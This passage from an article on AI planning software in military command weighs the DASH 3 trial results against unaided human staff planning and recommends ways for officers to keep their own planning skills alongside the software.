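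The obvious objection is that unaided human planning is not good enough to justify what would be given up to protect it. In DASH 3, people took about 19 minutes, and more than half of their plans were not viable. A commander who insisted on such plans to keep the staff in practice could get people killed. Human staffs also defer to superiors, share blind spots and hide political choices in their assumptions. Commanders rarely check all of a human staff's plan before approving it, either.

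This reply is strong for the task in DASH 3, where software could draw on a complete set of weapons data that people had to memorize quickly, but it is weaker for command as a whole. The briefing gave both sides the commander's intent, so the trial did not test whether software can decide what a campaign should achieve or recognize when the intent no longer makes sense. People who failed at an unfamiliar problem in an hour might also have done much better after a month's training.

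Software can teach operators as well as replace them. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would first think of sending a reconnaissance plane to investigate something, but that DASH 2 had made him consider satellites, which would not put a crew in danger. He also realized that he lacked the training to use other services' equipment well. Combining tools from competing companies, as the Air Force does, might also reduce shared blind spots, provided the companies don't all build on the same underlying model.

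Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that military academies use written accounts of how commanders reached their decisions, exercises in which others challenge those decisions, and methods of working that need no computer. Staffs could apply the same idea during routine planning by having officers sketch their own plans before they see the machine's. Each officer would then have something to compare with the software's first choice. Staffs don't have time for this in a missile attack, but they often do when preparing for the next day.
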